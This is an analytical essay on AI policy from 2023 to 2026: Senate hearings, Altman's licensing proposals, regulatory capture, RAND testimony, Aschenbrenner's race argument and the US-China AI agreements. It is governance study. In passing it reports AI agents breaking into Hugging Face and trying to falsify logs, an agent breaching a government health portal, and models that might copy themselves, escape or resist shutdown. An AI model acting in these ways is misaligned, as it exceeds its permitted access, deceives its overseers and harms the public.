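There is strong evidence that OpenAI had access to lawmakers. Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023) reports that Altman was in the capital in late January 2023, explaining to lawmakers what ChatGPT could and could not do. He also told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to AGI, according to a passage from the article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

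The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) reported that by early June, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress and had demonstrated ChatGPT to more than 20 lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol. Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings that spring, mostly with junior staff.

Officials in Washington would therefore have heard about AGI whether or not safety organizations spoke to them, though few members of Congress seem to have taken up the idea at the time. The organizations' silence could only have left officials with fewer people to ask about it.

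### What Altman proposed

On May 16, Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher known for criticizing the technology. KTVZ (2023) reported that senators "heaped praise" on the companies. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation, according to the transcript Hendrix published.

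Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules. Altman wanted an agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. He also wanted mandatory safety tests of, for example, whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by outside experts. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people.

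Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that requiring labels on AI-generated images did not need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed and said he wanted licenses for models approaching AGI, not for models with 2023 capabilities.

He expanded on this six days later in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought AI systems might outperform experts in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest projects and restrict their deployment. They also suggested developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. But they opposed licenses and audits for models below a high threshold, and compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies.

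The timing suited OpenAI, because the proposals would not have applied to anything it was selling. The three co-founders also argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Readers who accept that argument have little left to discuss except how to build superintelligence.

Altman's rules also left out disclosure of training data, which both Marcus and Montgomery requested. Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on. Senators at the same hearing wanted songwriters and local newspapers to be able to claim payment for their work, and disclosure would have helped them do so.

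However, a company that cared only about its sales would probably not have suggested an annual limit on progress. Altman also agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business. Companies also disagreed about regulation. Montgomery resisted a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

Senators did some of the framing themselves. Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told them what was. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not mention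 extinction, though he signed a statement about it two weeks later.

### Who gave this reason in 2023

Marcus came closest to making this argument at the time. He told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us", and that government needed independent scientists to examine models before companies released them widely. He had turned from technical writing to policy in February, after Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney on the market despite its alarming behavior. But he did not represent the organizations that had kept quiet about AGI, or explain why they should speak up. Ian Hogarth argued for neutral testing in Britain out of a similar distrust of companies that assess themselves.

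People in AI safety seem to have argued mostly in retrospect that silence left the framing to industry. The forum post of March 2023 relied on AGI's new prominence, and MIRI's account of its change of strategy stressed failing research and a surprisingly receptive public. The fullest version of the argument came in 2026, when Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the AI safety community had worked behind the scenes to avoid setting off a race, and that this had created a vacuum which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and violent individuals were now filling. Leading the Future, a network of political funds with money from AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million.

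That criticism concerns a slightly different silence, since the writer mainly complained that insiders had ignored the public while talking to the policymakers they could reach. Safety organizations' earlier reticence also cannot fully explain the lobbyists' strength, because the organizations had been testifying and briefing for three years by then, and a fund with $75 million can get politicians' attention however much its opponents talk.

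### How independent the alternative was

The claim that independent groups would give officials a better account is the hardest to defend, partly because many of the groups had close connections to the companies. Dario Amodei ran one of the companies, and the heads of three signed the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the field's policy work, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI co-founders thanked Jade Leung in their post on superintelligence, and by October she had joined the British Taskforce.

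The AI safety field's ties to AI companies go back at least to the founding of OpenAI, which Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* partly motivated, according to Transformer. The same article describes a survey, from about 2024, that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, asked people to imagine that the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people deeply worried about climate change. Another, Richard Ngo, said that outsiders struggle to trust the field's stated motives when these so often lead to the same results as seeking power.

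An official could reasonably discount such advice, but organizations with shared origins still made different proposals. When Hawley asked about the pause letter, Altman told the senators that "the frame of the letter is wrong" because safety standards mattered more than pausing for a fixed number of months. No company seeking investment would propose the worldwide shutdown that MIRI came to favor.

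A speaker's affiliation alone doesn't show whether their advice to officials went against their own interests. The compulsory tests Amodei requested would have applied to Anthropic's next product, while the licenses Altman proposed would have come later. Some safety researchers with no company to protect told officials less about loss of control than Amodei did.

The best evidence that outside voices made a difference is the contrast between two hearings of the same subcommittee. In May, when two company executives and Marcus testified, loss of control came up only in passing, as when Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Marcus remarked near the end that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". In July, when Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified beside Amodei, senators spent much more time on loss of control.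 The extinction statement had appeared between the hearings, so the witnesses were not the only cause of the change. Bengio and Russell were university professors, so the contrast is better evidence for the influence of independent scientists than for that of safety organizations.

Even if every safety organization had stayed silent, officials in Washington would have heard from people outside the AI companies. Researchers concerned with AI's present effects were already speaking out, and they framed the issue quite differently. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), in its response to the pause letter, attributed AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and called for transparency, accountability and protection for workers. DAIR recirculated that response when CAIS published its statement. An official who listened only to DAIR would have heard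 plenty of criticism of AI companies but very little about loss of control. The argument for speaking up is therefore stronger for loss of control than for AI policy in general.

### Publicity and regulatory capture

Some critics thought the warnings themselves served the companies, because saying that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The writer Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he does not intend to start.

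The other charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Senator Josh Hawley told the witnesses in May that this had usually happened to American agencies over the past century. He preferred to let people sue AI companies. Marcus warned of rules that did little except keep out smaller competitors.

Fixed costs are one way this can happen. Suppose a license costs $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on the license, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. Altman answered that the rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and leave room for start-ups and open-source projects. That would protect companies that stay small, but a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to pay for a license as soon as its models crossed the threshold,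 possibly long before it had earned much from them.

Companies can also gain influence through their expertise. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, predicted that their scientists would "run circles around" a new agency that had none of its own. Such an agency might well accept a company's offer to recommend staff.

Defenders of the warnings pointed out that many signers had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Bruce Schneier and Bill McKibben did not run AI laboratories. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole statement was marketing, though it does not apply to the executives who signed. Marcus, who had little reason to flatter OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting beside him. Even Rushkoff allowed that most signers meant well, but a sincere warning can also be good for business.

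IBM asked for rules about elections and hiring, and Yann LeCun of Meta dismissed the danger of extinction. If talk of extinction were simply good advertising, one might expect every AI company to use it. A critic could reply that a company in the lead gains more from licensing than its followers do, which fits OpenAI and IBM reasonably well but does not explain why professors signed.

*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents to show that OpenAI had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to *OpenAI lobbied in the EU for the relaxation of regulation* (Mezha.Media, 2023), OpenAI told European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk". Several of the company's amendments ended up in the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

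This was less contradictory than it looked, because Altman had openly asked for light rules now and strict ones later. But the European rules OpenAI was resisting were close to becoming law and likely to burden it soon, while the American licenses were only an idea.

In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier call for a licensing agency. Defenders of the 2023 warnings cite such resistance as evidence against capture, since a company trying to shut out its rivals should have kept asking for licenses. The resistance is much weaker evidence against the charge that the warnings were publicity, because someone who warns of danger for attention has no reason to want the rules. The politics had also changed by then, and Altman may have dropped a proposal that no longer had a chance.

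OpenAI was still trying to shape AI law in June 2026. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* reported that the company wanted several important states to pass the same law, which would act as a national standard in the absence of one from Congress. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) doubted that executives' grand proposals would get far in Congress, which had repeatedly failed to legislate on technology. Companies that help set the terms of a debate may still not get the law they asked for, but a long debate that produces no law is a fairly good result for those that want to avoid regulation.

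### Critics of AGI as a frame

A deeper objection is that safety groups and companies were both telling officials that AGI is coming soon and will transform everything. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argued that this promise skews debates about AI's effects on society and makes the industry's current direction seem inevitable and, in the United States, necessary for prosperity and global dominance. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, examined statements by AGI's leading promoters and concluded that inflated promises had drawn unprecedented money and political attention to something nobody had clearly defined or shown to be feasible.

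The charge of inevitability fits the OpenAI co-founders' post well but the pause letter poorly, because the letter's whole point was that people could choose to stop. Still, an official who remembered only the claim that AGI was near might not notice the difference.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, attacked the idea of AGI itself. In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, he called AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarized an earlier version, in which Mueller argued that predictions of doom contain three connected fallacies: that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, that it would have human goals and a wish for self-preservation, and that superior calculation would give it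 overwhelming power.

His point about human goals is a fair criticism of much popular writing. But Bengio's account of loss of control required only a machine with a goal it could not achieve if switched off, not one with human desires. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did real damage, regardless of what, if anything, it wanted.

Mueller was also right that calculation alone gives a machine little power, so the danger of even a very capable model depends on what people let it use. Marcus had made a related point in May 2023, when he said he was frightened by AutoGPT, free software that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code.

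Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* relied on a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the advances of 2026 and covered one route to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. Russell had told the Senate that scaling would probably not be enough, but still wanted Congress to act early.

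The critics have a stronger case about definitions. In early 2026 a commentary in Nature declared that AGI already existed, and *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) replied that this was true only "if we squint". A law that took effect when AGI arrived would be nearly useless if experts examining the same models could disagree about whether it had arrived.

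Legislators can often avoid having to define AGI by leaving it out of the text. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what a law should cover, Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but he preferred to define dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. An inspector can test for those without deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can't avoid definitions so easily. Under Alex Sobel's bill, courts would have to judge whether a system that nobody had built yet could get around human authorities.

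## Whether security engagement encouraged a race

People had kept quiet about AGI in the hope of preventing a race, but some of that race has since happened. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a government program to acquire AGI, and by late 2026 the Trump administration was calling the technology "super intelligence" and promising to stay ahead of China. Yet the same administration had agreed with China that each country would alert the other to serious AI incidents. It is hard to tell how much anyone's testimony, signature or briefing in 2023 contributed to either development.

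### How AI becomes a security issue

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to national security, which brings in security institutions and justifies measures that ordinary politics would not allow. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) treats it as a form of persuasion. Someone tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable and asks for such measures. The attempt succeeds if the audience agrees, whether or not the threat is real.

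Whether security engagement encourages a race depends largely on whose survival is at stake. The enemy is usually another nation when one nation's survival is at stake, but other nations are possible partners when the threat is to all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put the CAIS extinction statement in the second group, which they call "macrosecuritization".

Securitization can slow a race because security institutions have powers that other agencies lack, such as banning exports, keeping research secret and watching foreign laboratories. But it can start a race too, because the same institutions have to consider what would happen if an enemy got a dangerous capability first. An official who hears that AI could disable a country's computer networks will want to know how to prevent such an attack and how to carry one out against another country.

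One measure can have both effects. If the US government makes AI companies protect their models from Chinese spies, it is acting out of rivalry, but the models also become harder for criminals to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also describe a much worse possibility, in which a country about to lose the race attacks its rival's data centers. They conclude that the outcome depends less on whom officials want to protect than on how they describe the threat and which measures they choose.

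The answer also depends on what counts as a race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons, though it could include an arms race in military AI. The discretion norm, however, came from a fear of hasty AI development, whether or not it involved weapons.

### What the Senate heard about a pause

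On April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny of RAND testified to the Senate subcommittee on military cybersecurity. Its senior Republican, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, asked the witnesses about the pause letter. Rounds thought pausing while competitors pulled ahead would be riskier than continuing, and he expected AI to decide all future contests between great powers.

Matheny answered that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate, according to the official transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He added that it was unclear whether democracies could make good use of a pause. He wanted them to keep their lead, and thought safety rules would help by attracting allies.

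The other two witnesses worked for companies that sold technology to the military, and they were more dismissive of a pause. Shyam Sankar of Palantir asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days". Josh Lospinoso of Shift5 expected adversaries to ignore a pause. Defense Daily reported that all three thought a pause was neither feasible nor militarily advisable.

That is a fair summary of their first answers, but Matheny's other remarks were less one-sided. He had already called for licenses and for limits on sharing powerful models. Later he said the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models.

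Someone who feared a race could still find the exchange discouraging. Matheny wanted more controls than most witnesses that year, yet he told a senator who already opposed a pause that nobody could hold other countries to one. He also didn't mention loss of control, the main reason to doubt that winning would make the country safe. But if he believed that nobody could verify a pause, he had to say so to be candid, and people who urge advisers to be direct have to accept that some will say restraint won't work.

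### RAND's "wonder weapon"

Matheny had not mentioned AGI. Two years later, on March 25, 2025, his colleague Jim Mitre gave the same subcommittee a statement entirely about it. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers. He then set out five problems:

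- AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back.
- It might shift the balance of power more broadly. Here Mitre thought that adopting a technology well had historically mattered more than inventing it first.
- It might teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act independently, escape human control and resist being turned off.
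- The race to build it might itself cause instability, and even war.

Mitre told senators about both the military advantages AI could offer and its dangers, but he began with the advantages. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, he urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to let military operators experiment with AI. He then recommended plans for emergencies, such as loss of control or a Chinese lead. Holden Karnofsky had worried about a similar order of presentation because he expected listeners to grasp AI's power and miss the danger.

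Mitre's fifth problem also applies to his own testimony. He warned that nations' beliefs about AGI, including whether it is feasible and whether the first to build it would gain an advantage, could matter as much as the technology itself. When a Senate witness says that AGI might produce a decisive weapon, officials in Washington and foreign officials who read the transcript become more likely to hold both beliefs. Mitre could reply that governments can't prepare for a danger unless people are allowed to describe it.

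Rounds, who by then chaired the subcommittee, said at the hearing that the Pentagon had to "rapidly harness" AI to outpace its adversaries. The Washington Times (2025) noted that he had just come from a private meeting with Cyber Command and other military offices, so his remark may have been unrelated to Mitre's testimony.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for winning

The most influential case for a race came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, on the team trying to find ways to control superintelligent systems. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns. That June he made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about the decade ahead. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

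Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China could still catch up, so the survival of the free world was at stake. He expected the American government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and thought AI labs were far from ready to protect their secrets from foreign spies.

He wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, and that failure could easily be catastrophic. But he thought a healthy lead would be decisive for safety, because a country two years ahead could spend one of those years on it, which a country two months ahead could not do. He therefore treated the danger as another reason to win.

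The argument is weakest on how the rival responds. A lead provides time only if the other side does not speed up, and a country that is told its survival depends on the outcome has a strong reason to speed up. *Against Aschenbrenner* objected that his essay made the dangerous world it described more likely. It drew on the work of Nathan Sears, who studied how governments dealt with threats to humanity in the 20th century and found that they mostly failed because they put their own nations first.

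Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation to Congress, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Followers of the discretion norm had feared almost exactly this, though the recommendation did not itself create a program. It came after Aschenbrenner's essay, but the timing doesn't show that the essay caused it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the essay brought the idea into the mainstream, but also that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years.

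AI companies also found the language of security useful. When the federal government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amazon wrote that policies favoring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leading in AI with national security, they have a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation, because any rule seems to help the enemy. Another worry is that the military might lower its safety standards to keep up with a rival. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that these standards, which define how much risk is acceptable, can set precedents for civilian systems, so a lower standard may spread.

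### Controls and agreements

Security institutions have also restrained AI development, at least in China, most clearly through US controls on advanced chips. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department extended these controls to chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without importing chips. The best chip that China could still buy under license was Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

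Chip controls slow China down, but they also give it a reason to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were building their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rules. Officials could support these controls whether they wanted to win the race or slow it, so the controls are weak evidence of which aim mattered more.

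Government testing is less ambiguous. Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, kept testing models for loss of control. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, which was close to what Matheny had asked for that April. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that drug and aircraft makers face similar rules that are not presented as a response to an emergency. They think a system in which the government registered and controlled every powerful model probably would have to be.

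In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officials still had to decide what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested counting an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country. He pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

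Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the United States and China might not be able to achieve much more than these limited results. The United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews formal models of technology races, in which closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous.

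The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward he announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, which goes well beyond military operations. Neither statement includes a way for one country to check the other.

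At home, the administration preferred cooperating with companies to regulating them. On September 29 it released an executive order together with a voluntary accord, a choice the vice president praised (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

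Signers of the AI accord met US officials on December 3 to set some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The controls should ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is a modest version of preventing loss of control, but none of the agreed milestones limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build it.

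This fits Trump's stated position. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent likewise said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

In the same race models, investment in safety sometimes raises the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems. Suppose a company will release a system only if the risk of a serious accident is 6 percent or less. The risk today is 10 percent, so the company waits a year, and the risk falls to 4 percent. If new safety work cuts today's risk to 6 percent, the company releases the system immediately, and the public faces a risk of 6 percent instead of 4 percent. A voluntary audit could have this effect if it reassures a company without giving anyone the power to delay a release.

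### What came before 2023

Much of the contest with China is older than the open engagement. The United States imposed its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Years earlier, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up as an advisory body, had presented AI as a matter of rivalry. The commission text that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed refers to China 696 times. Of the passages they coded in it, 10.67 percent concerned militarization and 3.34 percent regulation, compared with 1.60 and 20.32 percent in Biden's order. A national security commission will naturally write more about the military, but its report shows that officials did not need ChatGPT or AI safety organizations to see AI as a contest.

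Rounds had also formed his view before Matheny testified. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, three weeks before the testimony, he told Fox News that a pause would hold the country back unless the Chinese Communist Party could show that it was pausing too (*Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*).

Other people also brought the idea of AGI into security circles. Henry Kissinger's last book was about AI, and Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* names his co-authors as Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* puts more of the responsibility on AI laboratories, which increasingly described AI as a contest between nations and sought support from the national security apparatus.

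The chip controls are a more awkward case. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware, and partly to a broader American interest in technologies that rivals cannot easily replace. Compute governance was a common topic among AI governance researchers. CSET, which Matheny had founded, had advised officials on chips, and he had worked at the White House before joining RAND. This does not show that he or CSET shaped the controls. If people worried about AGI did help shape them, they did so while the discretion norm was still in force, so keeping quiet about AGI would not have kept them out of the contest with China.

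| Government action | Date | Likely effect on a race | Possible link to open engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US controls on AI chips | October 2022 | Slows China, but encourages it to make chips | None, since they came first |
| Biden's reporting rules | October 2023 | Slight restraint | Resemble Matheny's proposal |
| Commission's call for an AGI program | 2024 | Acceleration, if Congress agreed | Followed Aschenbrenner's essay |
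| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | Slight restraint | Loss of control was by then a familiar idea, but AI agents had also caused real incidents |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Slight restraint, if companies comply | The same |
| Controls on remote access to chips | November 2026 | Slows China, but may provoke it | No clear link |

### How to tell the causes apart

Dated internal documents would help most. If a draft of the commission's report proposed an AGI program before June 2024, Aschenbrenner's essay could not have been the original cause. If the idea first appeared in July with a reference to him, the essay very likely was the cause. For 2023, records of who briefed whom, and of what an agency planned before and after the briefing, would help show whether the briefing changed its plans. But security agencies may keep such documents secret for decades.

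One small piece of evidence of this kind is already public. Mitre cites Yoshua Bengio's Senate testimony of July 2023 in a footnote to his explanation that an AGI might resist being turned off. Mitre, a security analyst, took the idea of loss of control from a scientist who chose to speak openly and presented it to senators responsible for military cybersecurity. The footnote does not show that any of the senators acted on it.

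Researchers could also ask officials what changed their minds. Interviews would be quicker to get than secret files, but people often forget what persuaded them or prefer a flattering explanation. An official is more likely to remember reading the intelligence than being impressed by a visitor. Interviewers would learn more by asking about particular decisions and checking the answers against calendars and emails.

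A third approach is to compare countries. Suppose researchers scored how strongly each government treated AGI as a prize, from 0 to 100. Between 2022 and 2026, the average score rises from 20 to 60 in countries where safety organizations engaged officials, and from 20 to 45 elsewhere. The first increase is larger by (60 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 15 points, which might be the effect of engagement.

But advocates went mainly to the United States and Britain, which already had leading AI laboratories and might have become more competitive anyway. If having such laboratories accounts for 12 of the 15 points, at most 3 can be attributed to the advocates. So few countries matter that nobody could estimate this split accurately.

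Individual cases, though, offer some evidence that engagement did not encourage a race. Zhu Songchun asked China for a national AGI program in early March 2023, before most of the open engagement in the West. Britain, which brought safety researchers furthest into government, created a testing institute rather than a crash program to build AGI. But Britain had far less money than the United States and was not competing with China for military supremacy, so the researchers it hired may have had little to do with its restraint.

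### Harm, help or neither

Openness arguably did the harm that Karnofsky had feared. In 2023 well-known scientists and executives told governments that AI might become powerful enough to end humanity, which made AGI a respectable subject. RAND and Aschenbrenner then described AGI as a possible source of decisive advantage, a commission asked for a program to build it, and companies cited national security when they asked for lighter rules. By 2026 the president was resisting guardrails to stay ahead.

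Each of those steps happened, but the connections between them are mostly guesswork. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and could have written his essay even if no safety organization had visited Washington. Rounds opposed a pause because of China, and ChatGPT alone could have made other officials take AGI seriously.

Defenders of open engagement can point out that officials would have seen AI as a contest anyway, and that the advocates gave them a reason for caution. By 2025 RAND listed loss of control among national security problems. By late 2026 two rival governments were discussing how to keep AI under human control, and Britain had spent three years learning how to test for dangerous behavior. Governments would have been less able to respond to the alarming incidents of 2026 if nobody had prepared them to recognize the problem.

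However, the incidents may deserve more of the credit. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and tried to falsify the logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Officials might have wanted a hotline after these breaches even if they had never heard of the extinction statement. And the agreements they reached are mostly voluntary or hard to verify.

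Rounds's record supports the view that openness made little difference. He put competition with China first in March 2023, before he heard from Matheny, and again at the April hearing. In 2025 he wanted the military to adopt AI faster. His position seems to have changed little after he heard two RAND witnesses, one who did not mention AGI and one who spoke of little else.

But he is only one senator, and he had firm views before anyone from RAND testified about ChatGPT. Engagement could have had more influence on officials who did not. The overall effect could also seem small because the same warnings persuaded some officials to build AGI faster and others to test it more carefully. Even if these led to equal numbers of policies, their consequences would not cancel out, because a government-backed AGI program could do harm that a testing institute has no power to stop.
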